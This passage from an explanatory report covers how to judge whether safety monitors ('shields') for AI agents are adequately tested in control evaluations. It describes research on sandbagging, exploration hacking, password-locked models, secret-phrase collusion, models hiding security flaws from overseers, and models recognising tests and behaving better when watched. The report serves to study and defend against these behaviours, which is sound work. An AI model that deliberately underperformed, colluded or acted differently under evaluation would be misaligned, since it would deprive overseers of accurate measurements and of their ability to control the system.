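New attackers were working on the same ciphers. A long record of failed attacks is evidence about the attackers who made them, so it can lose much of its value when better attackers arrive. Suppose human experts have a 2% chance each year of finding a certain kind of weakness if it exists. They would then have a 55% chance of missing it for 30 years, so 30 years without a find cuts the odds that it exists only by about half. If AI attackers have a 50% chance of finding it in a year, one year in which they fail is as much evidence as about 34 years of failure by human experts.

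Better attackers can also rebuild confidence quickly. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hopes that in the best case AI will bring real confidence in the mathematical problems chosen for the new standards. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of its models had found a way to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The work took about 60 hours, and HAWK was still a candidate for the new standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system depended on HAWK yet, so the discovery did no harm and may have prevented later harm.

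A new shield has been tested much less than the best-known ciphers, which are public, have stayed the same for decades and have attracted experts from all over the world who would become famous by breaking them. The office assistant's judge may be three months old and have faced one hired team. But an operator only needs the shield to withstand the model running behind it, not every future attacker. If the red team has used attackers at least as capable as that model, improved models elsewhere don't undo the result unless the operator installs one.

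### Comparing what two teams found

If two teams search independently, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose team A finds 12 distinct weaknesses in a shield and team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of the weaknesses that A found. If B also found half of all the weaknesses there are, its 10 finds imply a total of 20:

- estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

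Together the teams found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

The estimate assumes that the weaknesses A found were no easier for B to find than the rest. Suppose the shield has another 20 weaknesses too subtle for either team. The two lists would be the same, and so would the estimate, but the true number left would be 24. Teams with similar training tend to find the same weaknesses, and two copies of one AI model even more so, which makes the estimate too low. The teams must also attack the same version of the shield, without repairs in between. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it can't help interpret a clean result.

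An operator with one team and many campaigns can use the Chao1 estimator, which appears in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026). It estimates the number of unseen kinds from the kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice:

- estimated number missed = (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)

If the campaigns found six weaknesses once and three twice, the estimate is 36/6, or six more weaknesses not yet found. The estimate assumes the finds are exchangeable, but a team that spends a week on one idea produces a run of related finds. Shuffling such data, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* does with its own grouped samples, smooths the curve but does not make the samples independent.

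*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) argues that testers of ordinary software should estimate the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect instead of counting defects, because ten defects behind an obscure menu trouble fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. The paper estimates this chance as the share of reports that describe a defect nobody else reported. This is the Good–Turing estimate again, and it is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in 53% of the samples.

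That argument depends on users running into defects by chance. An untrusted model might go straight to a defect in an obscure menu. The number of weaknesses left in a shield therefore matters even if each is very rarely encountered, because the model may need only one to get past it.

### Hiding flaws for the red team to find

Another way to check the red team's search is to plant flaws in the shield without telling the team. Suppose the team finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, along with 9 real ones. If it found the same three-quarters share of the real flaws, there were 12, and 3 remain. With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the find rate runs from 51% to 91%, which puts the number of real flaws between about 10 and 18.

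Unlike the overlap estimate, the share of planted flaws found helps to interpret a clean result, because it is a rough estimate of *q*₁, the chance that a campaign breaks a weak shield. However, Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch these models.

Testing the red team with planted flaws assumes that these are as hard to find as real ones. But people can plant only flaws they can think of, and the worrying flaws are those only a more capable model would notice. One improvement would be to give the team an old shield with a real but subtle weakness that the original testers missed and that was found after release, provided the team hasn't heard about it.

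### Extrapolating to more attempts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a test of a few hundred or thousand queries to predict which rare behaviours would appear across millions. A query can have a small chance of producing harmful output even if it never does so in the test. They measure this probability for each query and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

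For a query with probability *p*, they calculate a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the most dangerous in 100,000.

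When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes for that task, the method guessed too low 34% of the time. Some error is unavoidable because the worst query is partly a matter of luck. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a formula for the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a level *τ*:

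- P(worst of *n* exceeds *τ*) = 1 − P(one query is at or below *τ*)^*n*

If exactly one query in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%, the worst of 100,000 will exceed it about 63% of the time.

This seems to apply naturally to a shield, since the judge already scores every blocked e-mail. If the judge caught all 1,000 leaking e-mails the red team wrote, the lowest scores would show how close the team came to the threshold, and the operator could extend the line to 100,000 e-mails.

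The extrapolation works only if the tail stays straight and the test includes every kind of query that produces the worst cases later. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the extrapolation can fail on real data. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a response to user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million will turn up about 100 times in ten billion, but it will probably be missing from a test of a million, and a line fitted to the common cases can't reveal it.

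Jones and colleagues also assume attackers who don't adapt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures by moving towards the prompts that cause them, so its results no longer show how probable those failures were. Their method estimates that probability in stages. If 10% of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and 30% of those reach the target, the probability of the target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. But this figure applies to one way of generating prompts, and the results varied substantially when Eshra and colleagues chose another. An untrusted model that learns from each blocked e-mail doesn't draw its next one from any fixed distribution, so extending the red team's line to 100,000 e-mails predicts only how the same red team would do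 with that many, though this is a useful check on whether the team stopped too early.

### Who gains from a weak red team

A developer who wants to release an agent has a reason to prefer a weak red team. A strong team costs more, takes longer and is more likely to find something that delays the release, while a clean result looks the same whichever team produced it. This incentive matters even if no one cheats. The developers in the image studies could have run the attacks that later defeated their defences, but they had little reason to keep looking once they had the result they hoped for.

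Kaur holds that better methods cannot remove this conflict of interest, so evaluation needs to be independent. In Kaur's view, the main job of outside evaluators is to judge whether a test is designed well enough to support the claim the developer wants to make.

Several kinds of outside tester already exist. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that their own tests might have missed, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports. A rival has the skill and some motive to find flaws, but two companies that test each other may also learn to go easy on each other. Government testers don't sell a competing product. In May 2026 more companies signed testing agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to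 Federal National Security Tests*. But government support for testing can change. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which praises the centre's experts, cites a June Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in the centre.

Independence can also make a red team weaker. Outsiders who see less of the code, or get two weeks instead of two months, may search less well than the developer's own staff. If the developer chooses and pays them, they may also worry about being hired again.

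Cryptographers reduce the problem by letting anyone attack a scheme and making success easy to check. Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that people who find a complete break can send others the code to run. Breaking a shield is often just as easy to demonstrate, for example by showing that an e-mail with personal data got past it. An operator could therefore pay outsiders for each successful attack, which gives them a reason to keep looking after the developer would have stopped.

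Planted flaws can also stop a developer from benefiting from a weak red team. If an outside body hides the flaws and publishes the share that the team found, everyone can see when the team missed most of them.

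## Whether the model's full ability has been brought out

To attack as well as the untrusted model could, a red team usually has to use that model, since people and weaker models may not think of everything it would. The team picks the target, but the model plans the steps and writes the e-mails, so the attack is weaker if the model performs below its ability. If the office assistant words its leaks less cleverly in the test than it could, the evaluation will underestimate the risk, and extra runs won't correct the error. The elicitation premise assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the test.

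### Three causes of poor performance

A model may do badly because the testers gave it unclear instructions or poor tools, because it has had too little training for the task, or because it is holding back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These causes can produce similar scores but require different remedies.

Testers can usually fix problems with instructions and tools by putting in more effort, such as rewriting the prompt, allowing more time or adding software the model lacks. Other obstacles are habits of the model itself. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, includes 32 transcripts in which a model gave up on a task although it had plenty of resources left. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety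 research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused some of the work. When refusals are open, the red team can at least tell that it hasn't seen the model's full ability.

A model may also have the knowledge a task needs but little practice in using it. Training on the task can fix this if the testers know what good performance looks like. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI control group Redwood Research, points out that testers may not know this. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that found its own approach.

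More effort of this kind doesn't prevent sandbagging, because a model that aims to look weak can do so under any prompt. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains that a misaligned model would have this aim in a control evaluation because the developer may deploy it under closer scrutiny, or not at all, if it attacks too well. Testers therefore have to change the model or find evidence that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

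### What fine-tuning can bring out

Fine-tuning changes a model by continuing its training on a chosen task. In supervised fine-tuning, the testers supply good answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the model's internal weights until it produces answers like them. Redwood Research describes what this should guarantee, provided that the test resembles the training:

- ability brought out ≥ the lower of the ability shown in the demonstrations and the model's ability to imitate them

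If testers fine-tune a model on the moves of chess grandmasters and it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably below that level before the training too. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been far better before, and the training would not reveal this.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can take a model beyond human ability, but it can reinforce only what the model tries. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success for training to build on. If it deliberately keeps its success rate at one in a billion, which researchers call exploration hacking, the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts is about 0.001%.

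Reinforcement learning should therefore bring out an ability when testers can recognise success and the model sometimes tries what works. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that the first condition is nearly enough. His hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task and people can check whether it has done so, existing training methods can get it to do the task. One reply describes an exception. Suppose copies of a model share a secret phrase that tells them to act together. Testers could check whether a given phrase has that effect, but if the model almost never says the right one, training has no successes to reinforce.

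The red team can easily check whether an attack by the office assistant succeeds, by putting invented medical records in the mailbox and seeing whether they reach an unapproved address. Demonstrations are harder to get, because the team can demonstrate only attacks that people or trusted models have already found. Supervised fine-tuning can bring the model up to the level of those attacks if it is able to imitate them. Getting better attacks from it depends on reinforcement learning, and therefore on which attacks the model tries during training.

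A model could in principle subvert supervised fine-tuning (SFT) too, by steering how the training changes it. Evan Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, expected this to be quite tricky. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports that view with evidence from attempts to make a model's safety training survive later fine-tuning. One method optimises the model's weights directly to achieve this, yet several hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undo the result. A model trying to steer its own training has fewer means than researchers who can edit its weights, so it should find the task even harder. The argument covers models of roughly human ability, and better methods of protecting safety training from fine-tuning would weaken it.

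### Experiments with models built to hide an ability

Testers can't be sure what a real model is hiding, so researchers build models with a known hidden ability and measure how much of it each procedure recovers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations that were often wrong gave worse results, regardless of how many were used. Reinforcement learning also often recovered the ability.

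UK AISI made the problem harder by turning it into a game between two teams. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models for a blue team to investigate. Two of the models underperformed on some tests. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, and the only model it declared fit to deploy was sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

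Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task raised both sandbagging models to at least their full performance. The blue team ran out of time to try this on one of the models, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed that result after the game. Training on other tasks did not recover the hidden ability of the model that underperformed on only one kind of test.

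The same training also improved some honest models, in one case by 10 percentage points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. One sandbagging model gained about 35 points, although its password raised its score by only 13. These extra gains are a serious drawback for detecting sandbagging, but a smaller one for a control evaluation. If fine-tuning makes the red team's attacker somewhat better than the deployed model, the test is conservative.

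Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models specifically to resist reinforcement learning. The original model passed about 65% of test cases on a set of programming problems, and the altered one passed about 20% in the situations where it was meant to hold back. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the ability when the alteration was weak and almost none when it was strong. Supervised fine-tuning then restored even the strongly altered model in about 100 steps, using good answers from a smaller model. On biology questions, 10 steps of training, with examples drawn from a set of 2,560, raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. (Reinforcement learning had made accuracy worse there, although it rewarded correct answers.)

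Testers can even recover an ability without training the model. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it held back. They then set the components that differed to their honest values while the model worked. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the performance gap, as much as fine-tuning did, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right components. It recovered nothing from models with another kind of lock, which disrupts their processing afresh at every step. The method also requires examples of the model performing honestly, which testers may not have if a real model holds back whenever it sees that kind of task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions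 on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one.

### Why success on test models may not carry over

These recovery rates are high, but the models may have been easy cases. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a few rounds of prompting can recover an ability, the test model was weak, and the result is little evidence of how well the procedure would work on a more capable one. They built a harder case, in which a model looks for security flaws in code on behalf of a weaker overseer. The original model found about 71% of the difficult flaws, and the overseer found about 8%. The altered model reported flaws that the overseer could have found anyway and withheld the rest, though the withheld flaws often still appeared in its private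 reasoning.

Prompting failed to bring out this model's full ability, and training only partly succeeded. Finke and colleagues trained it on answers from the weaker overseer, which are mostly wrong on the difficult flaws. Their result is therefore consistent with the successes of supervised fine-tuning, which came from good demonstrations. But a red team would also lack good demonstrations if its model could devise attacks that nobody on the team could.

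A procedure can also succeed for a reason that won't apply to a real sandbagger. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, the test models were instructed to underperform. Training restored their performance by damaging their ability to follow those instructions, and didn't make them averse to sandbagging. The same training might not have affected a model with its own reasons for underperforming.

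Evidence on detection is also mixed. Jang and colleagues found that another AI model could reliably tell their sandbaggers from honest but weaker models by reading only the final answers. UK AISI's blue team could not do this with models that the red team had trained to make convincing mistakes. Adding random noise to the weights of Jang and colleagues' sandbaggers briefly improved their performance, which exposed them, but the method failed on all eleven models that Le and colleagues tested. So far, no detection method has worked well enough across these experiments for a red team to assume it would notice a sandbagging model.

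### Weighing a clean result

If a procedure brings out no dangerous ability, either the ability is absent or the procedure missed it. Only a positive control can show how likely it is that the procedure missed it. Jang and colleagues required that the reinforcement learning that failed on their altered models succeed on an unaltered one, because otherwise the failure might have meant only that the training was badly set up. METR built its collection of transcripts for a similar purpose, because it was using AI monitors to look for sandbagging and other misconduct and had no labelled examples to check them against.

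For the office assistant, the red team could take 20 old shields with known weaknesses and attack them with a reference model whose full ability it knows how to bring out. Suppose 16 of the 20 campaigns succeed, so that *q*₁, the chance of breaking a weak shield, is about 80%. Suppose also that *q*₀, the chance of breaking an acceptable one, is 5%. By the discrimination formula, each clean campaign against the new shield multiplies the odds that it is weak by

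- (1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21

Three clean campaigns divide the odds that the shield is weak by about 107, so an assessor who began with even odds would now put the chance at about 1%.

This calculation assumes that the real model performs as the reference model did. If the real model shows less of its ability and would break only 40% of weak shields, the same three clean campaigns divide the odds by four, leaving a 20% chance that the shield is weak. If it holds back enough to break weak shields no more often than acceptable ones, the chance stays at 50%. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the sandbagging problem, since nothing in the formula shows that the measured rate is too high for the model under test.

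An assessor usually won't know which case applies. Let *s* be the chance that the model holds back in this thorough way in every campaign, and otherwise performs like the reference model. Then *n* clean campaigns multiply the odds that the shield is weak by

- *s* + (1 − *s*) × [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

With *s* at 10%, three clean campaigns leave about a 10% chance that the shield is weak, and thirty leave about 9%. The factor can never fall below *s*, so no number of campaigns with this model can divide the odds of a weak shield by more than ten. Kaur uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that evidence from the tests cannot accumulate as it would from independent tests if one decision by the model shapes every result.

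The find rate is uncertain when there are few reference models. If a procedure succeeds on all *n* of them, and they are independent, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 76% for the eleven models in the experiment by Le and colleagues, but only 22% for the two sandbaggers in UK AISI's game. Both figures apply only to models of the same kind as those tested. The closest reference model an operator could use is probably a copy of the assistant's own model, trained to hide an ability it is known to have.

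### The circularity objection

An operator can run a control evaluation without judging the model's intentions. But the evaluation requires the model to attack as well as it can, and a malicious model has a reason to hold back. The operator therefore still seems to be trusting the model to try its hardest, even though the evaluation is meant to show that the model need not be trusted.

Training is one way out of this circle, because it pushes the model to perform well even if it would otherwise underperform. The evidence that this works is good when the red team can supply strong demonstrations, but much weaker for attacks that only the model could devise, since the team then has to rely on reinforcement learning. Redwood Research lists the red-team role among the cases where exploration hacking is easy, because the model can think of a plan that would work and not follow it.

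Using several models at once might make it harder for them to hide attacks. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes training all of them on the best attempt any of them makes. To keep an attack hidden, every model would have to avoid it, so they would need to agree on which attacks to avoid. If training on one withheld success made a model less inclined to withhold others, a single slip might lead to more. The experiments with password-locked models showed little sign of this happening quickly, although those models probably didn't really understand that they were sandbagging.

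Testers can also compare the model's performance with independent measures of its ability. They have grounds for suspicion if a model writes excellent software but attacks like a beginner, or if larger versions of it suddenly do worse than smaller ones. Redwood Research argues that sandbagging is hard for a model to sustain. Underperforming on only a few tasks may leave a noticeable gap in its abilities, and if it underperforms on many, its developers will probably train the behaviour away while making it more useful. But this argument requires a reliable expectation of how well the model should do, which Redwood Research concedes is missing for some unusual abilities.

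Expectations about a model's ability badly misled the blue team twice in UK AISI's game. One honest model was a copy of a small model, padded with inactive layers to look larger. The team expected it to do more than it could, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. In the first phase, the team put that chance at only 25% for a large model that was sandbagging by imitating the same small model. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

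Each reply can be useful even if it leaves some doubt, because it can lower *s*. If good demonstrations and consistent results on other tasks bring the chance of thorough sandbagging down from 10% to 1%, clean campaigns can divide the odds that the shield is weak by up to 100 instead of 10. An operator can reasonably argue for a figure that low when people know how to carry out the attacks, but for attacks beyond human skill there are no demonstrations to train on. Jang and colleagues also found that current leading models, given enough information about their training, can reason explicitly about suppressing their own exploration, which is some reason not to assume that *s* is tiny.

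## Whether test results carry over to deployment

If the red team has found the best attack the test allows, and the model has carried it out at full ability, the operator knows how the shield performs in the test. But the assistant will work in a real office, with different e-mails and more at stake, and will before long run on a newer model. The resemblance premise is that the worst case in the office is no worse than the worst case in the test. More trials can't support this premise, because they all take place in the test.

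### Why a low failure rate may not transfer

Suppose the office assistant's judge misses every leak about payroll and catches all others. If one in 10,000 leaking e-mails in the test is about payroll, the true miss rate there is 0.01%, and 1,000 trials have about a 90% chance of producing no miss. With no misses, the testers would correctly report a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. If the operator then gives the assistant to the payroll department, where 60% of leaks are about payroll, the miss rate becomes 60%.

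Kaur puts the argument in general form. Let *Q* be the distribution of actions in the test and *P* the distribution in deployment. Let *A* be a kind of action on which the shield always fails, and suppose it never fails on anything else. Then

- failure rate in the test = *Q*(*A*)
- failure rate in deployment = *P*(*A*)

The failure rate in testing, *Q*(*A*), can be arbitrarily close to zero while the failure rate in deployment, *P*(*A*), is arbitrarily close to one. A bound on the test failure rate therefore doesn't limit the deployment failure rate unless we add an assumption that links the two distributions.

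One such assumption is that no kind of action is more than *c* times as common in deployment as in the test. If the shield also misses each kind equally often in both places, then

- failure rate in deployment ≤ *c* × failure rate in the test

If *c* is 10, a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. In the payroll example *c* is 6,000, so the limit is useless. Ray's robustness margin links test results to deployment in another way, by adding a fixed allowance for changes to the text that the judge sees. The test supplies neither *c* nor the allowance, so somebody has to justify each number separately.

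Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks are meant to represent attacks. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with. An operator worried about an untrusted model has even less evidence, because the attacks in question haven't happened yet.

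A control evaluation avoids part of the problem because the red team chooses what to try. A team that noticed payroll leaks getting through would send nothing else, and it wouldn't matter how rare such e-mails were in the mailbox. But if the test mailbox contained no payroll data, even a perfect red team would miss the weakness. The test therefore has to include the right opportunities, though not in the right proportions. If *f* is the failure probability of a strategy, the resemblance premise holds whenever

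- for every strategy *s* open to the model in deployment, some strategy *s*′ open to it in the test has *f*(*s*′ in the test) ≥ *f*(*s* in deployment)

The best strategy in the test is then at least as successful as the best one in deployment.

### Stand-in tasks

Testers can't risk leaking real medical records to test the shield, so they use a stand-in task, which imitates the harm without causing it. The red team for the office assistant might use invented patients and an empty bank account. Kaur compares this with medical trials that measure a substitute for the outcome doctors care about. The substitute is useful only if it predicts the real outcome in the patients concerned.

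A stand-in task can differ from the real one if every difference makes the test harder for the shield. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) states that a failure rate measured in a test is an upper bound on the rate in deployment if the test conditions make the failure more likely. Two such differences are showing the red team the judge's scores and allowing it unlimited attempts.

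A single difference that makes attacks easier in deployment than in the test can invalidate the bound. For example, a test mailbox with fifty invented patients has fewer ways to disclose an illness than ten years of real correspondence, where a passing reference to an earlier message may reveal one. Testers can't assume that the red team's extra attempts make up for this unless they know the size of both effects. For each difference, they have to either make the test at least as favourable to the attacker as deployment or measure the difference's effect.

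Shields are easier to test at high stakes than most safeguards, because a shield approves or blocks an action before it takes effect. Testers can disconnect the payment tool and propose a transfer of $10 million, and the code that checks the cap will treat the request exactly as it would in deployment. They can also check whether invented patient records are a fair substitute for real ones by having the judge score e-mails about both, without sending any. If the judge misses 2% of the leaks with invented records and 6% of those with real ones, the invented records make leaks too easy to catch, and tests that use them understate the miss rate by 4 percentage points.

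### What the test record leaves out

A result may also fail to carry over because the testers recorded too little about what happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine this for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Much like a shield, the monitor either allows each manoeuvre the car plans or intervenes. It can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. They ask what an assessor can conclude from a log that records the number of errors but not their type.

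In one example, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference starts out 90% confident that the monitor errs less than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a somewhat weaker limit. Knowing the kind of error makes no difference while the monitor has made none, but it can make a large difference after the first. If that error follows about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows its kind needs roughly ten trillion further correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, while one who doesn't needs about a thousandth as many.

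The less informed assessor thus becomes confident sooner, which is the wrong way round. If the error is known to be a failure to intervene, a sceptic can argue that nearly all of good software's few errors might be needless interventions, which would make this error strong evidence that the software isn't good. When the log doesn't separate the two kinds of error, the calculation can't represent that possibility, though it may still be true. For the office assistant, a test report of "one error in a million actions" is hard to use if readers can't tell whether the shield released a medical record or blocked a lunch invitation.

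Salako and Muhammad also point out that if an intervention brakes the car and no crash follows, the log doesn't show whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened, and the result depends on their assumptions about other drivers. The office assistant's operator has an easier job, since someone can read a blocked e-mail and decide whether it contained personal data.

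### When the model recognises a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

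A model with these scores could behave well in tests and badly in real use. If its ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 89% could identify about 28% of real use while mistaking only 1% of tests for real use. A model that scores 76% could identify about 9% at the same error rate.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, but a model at work may not consider whether it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which Anthropic looked in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognized a test. Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models mention suspecting a test less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test.

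The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. The developers of Beam, a language model, compared how often it mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use, and found similar rates in all but one evaluation. They needed the comparison with ordinary use because models also suspect tests where there are none, and a model that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to behave differently in deployment. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, models classified real coding sessions as tests about half the time.

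The direction of the bias depends on what the test measures. In a propensity test, a model that behaves better when it recognises the test makes the estimate of misbehaviour too low. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. They also cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour. The estimate can also be too high. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it knows that its actions will have no consequences.

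An average score can't show how much a model's behavior differs between testing and deployment, however many tests it covers. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One misbehaves in every situation that looks like a test and in no realistic one, and the other misbehaves half the time in both. Each scores 50% on an evaluation with equal numbers of the two kinds of situation. Testers therefore have to measure misbehavior in each kind separately.

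In a control evaluation, the red team directs the model to attack, so the model can't hide an inclination to do harm by behaving well. A model that recognises the test can still hold back, which makes the estimated failure rate too low. It may instead attack more boldly because nothing real is at risk. That would raise the measured failure rate, but not above the worst case, which already includes attacks too risky for a cautious model to try. The main concern is therefore that the evaluation underestimates the failure rate and makes the shield look safer than it is.

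The learned judge may also respond to signs of a test. If invented names or an unusually tidy mailbox make leaks easier to spot, it will miss a smaller share of them in the test than in deployment. Testers can check for this by placing the same leak in an artificial mailbox and a real one and comparing the judge's scores.

Making tests more realistic helps, up to a point. Souly and colleagues collected records of their institute's use of Claude Code as a sample of real work. They observe that some tasks would reveal a test to the model in any setting, because developers probably don't yet use models for them. Testers of the office assistant don't face this problem, since sending e-mail and paying bills are its normal work.

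### How blocking changes what happens next

As a shortcut, testers sometimes let an agent run without the shield, then give the judge the agent's proposed actions and count how many violations it misses. This assumes that the agent would have proposed the same actions if the shield had blocked some of them.

Ray proves that such data can't determine how the agent and the shield will behave together. The proof compares two systems, which we can picture as assistants that each propose two actions. The first action has, say, a 10% chance of being forbidden. The judge gives every action the same score, so its scores don't distinguish forbidden actions from allowed ones. If the first action goes ahead, the second is harmless for both assistants. Without a shield, their records and the judge's scores are therefore statistically identical.

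The two assistants differ only after a block, so no number of unshielded runs can show which one the operator has. After a block, assistant A does something harmless, while assistant B proposes an action that has a 50% chance of being forbidden. An operator who wants no risk must block the first action with either assistant. With A that is enough, and the shield blocks 0.9 permitted actions per episode on average. With B the shield must also block the second action, which raises the average to 1.4. If the shield let the second action through, the risk would be zero with A and 50% with B.

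Another of Ray's examples has a judge that does provide information. The agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of those proposals are forbidden. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are forbidden. If the shield allows the proposal, the episode ends. If it blocks a high-scoring one, the agent makes a second proposal that gets a low score but is forbidden 60% of the time. Consider a shield that blocks only high scores:

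- risk without the shield = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%
- risk with the shield, judging by first proposals alone = 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%
- risk with the shield, including second proposals = 12% + 0.4 × 0.6 = 36%

The shortcut would put the risk at 12%, a third of its true value. A shield that records what it has blocked does better because it can give less weight to a low score that follows a high one. To hold the risk at 5%, it has to block an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a shield that uses only the current score and whether this is the first or second proposal.

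Ray also ran a small language model on AgentDojo's tasks with and without a shield, for 949 episodes in each condition. The attacks were prompt injections by outsiders, not attempts by the agent itself. The shield cut successful attacks from 45 (4.7%) to 4 (0.4%). To do this, it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the 560 episodes of office work, no attack succeeded even without the shield, yet the shield reduced completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

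In a separate rerun, Ray compared each of 389 episodes with and without the shield. The attack succeeded only without the shield in 34 episodes and only with it in 5. Ray attributes the five to blocks that sent the agent down a different path, where another attack worked. Some of the five may be due to chance, because results varied between runs even with the same setup. Without a shield, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the main experiment and 38 in the rerun. The five cases are therefore weak evidence of how often blocking matters, though the proof that it can matter doesn't depend on them.

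A control evaluation can account for feedback by keeping the shield on and letting the model respond to each block. The details of the shield's response should also match deployment. If the deployed assistant receives a message explaining why the shield refused an e-mail, the assistant in the test should receive it too, since it may use the explanation to decide what to try next.

### New models and altered safeguards

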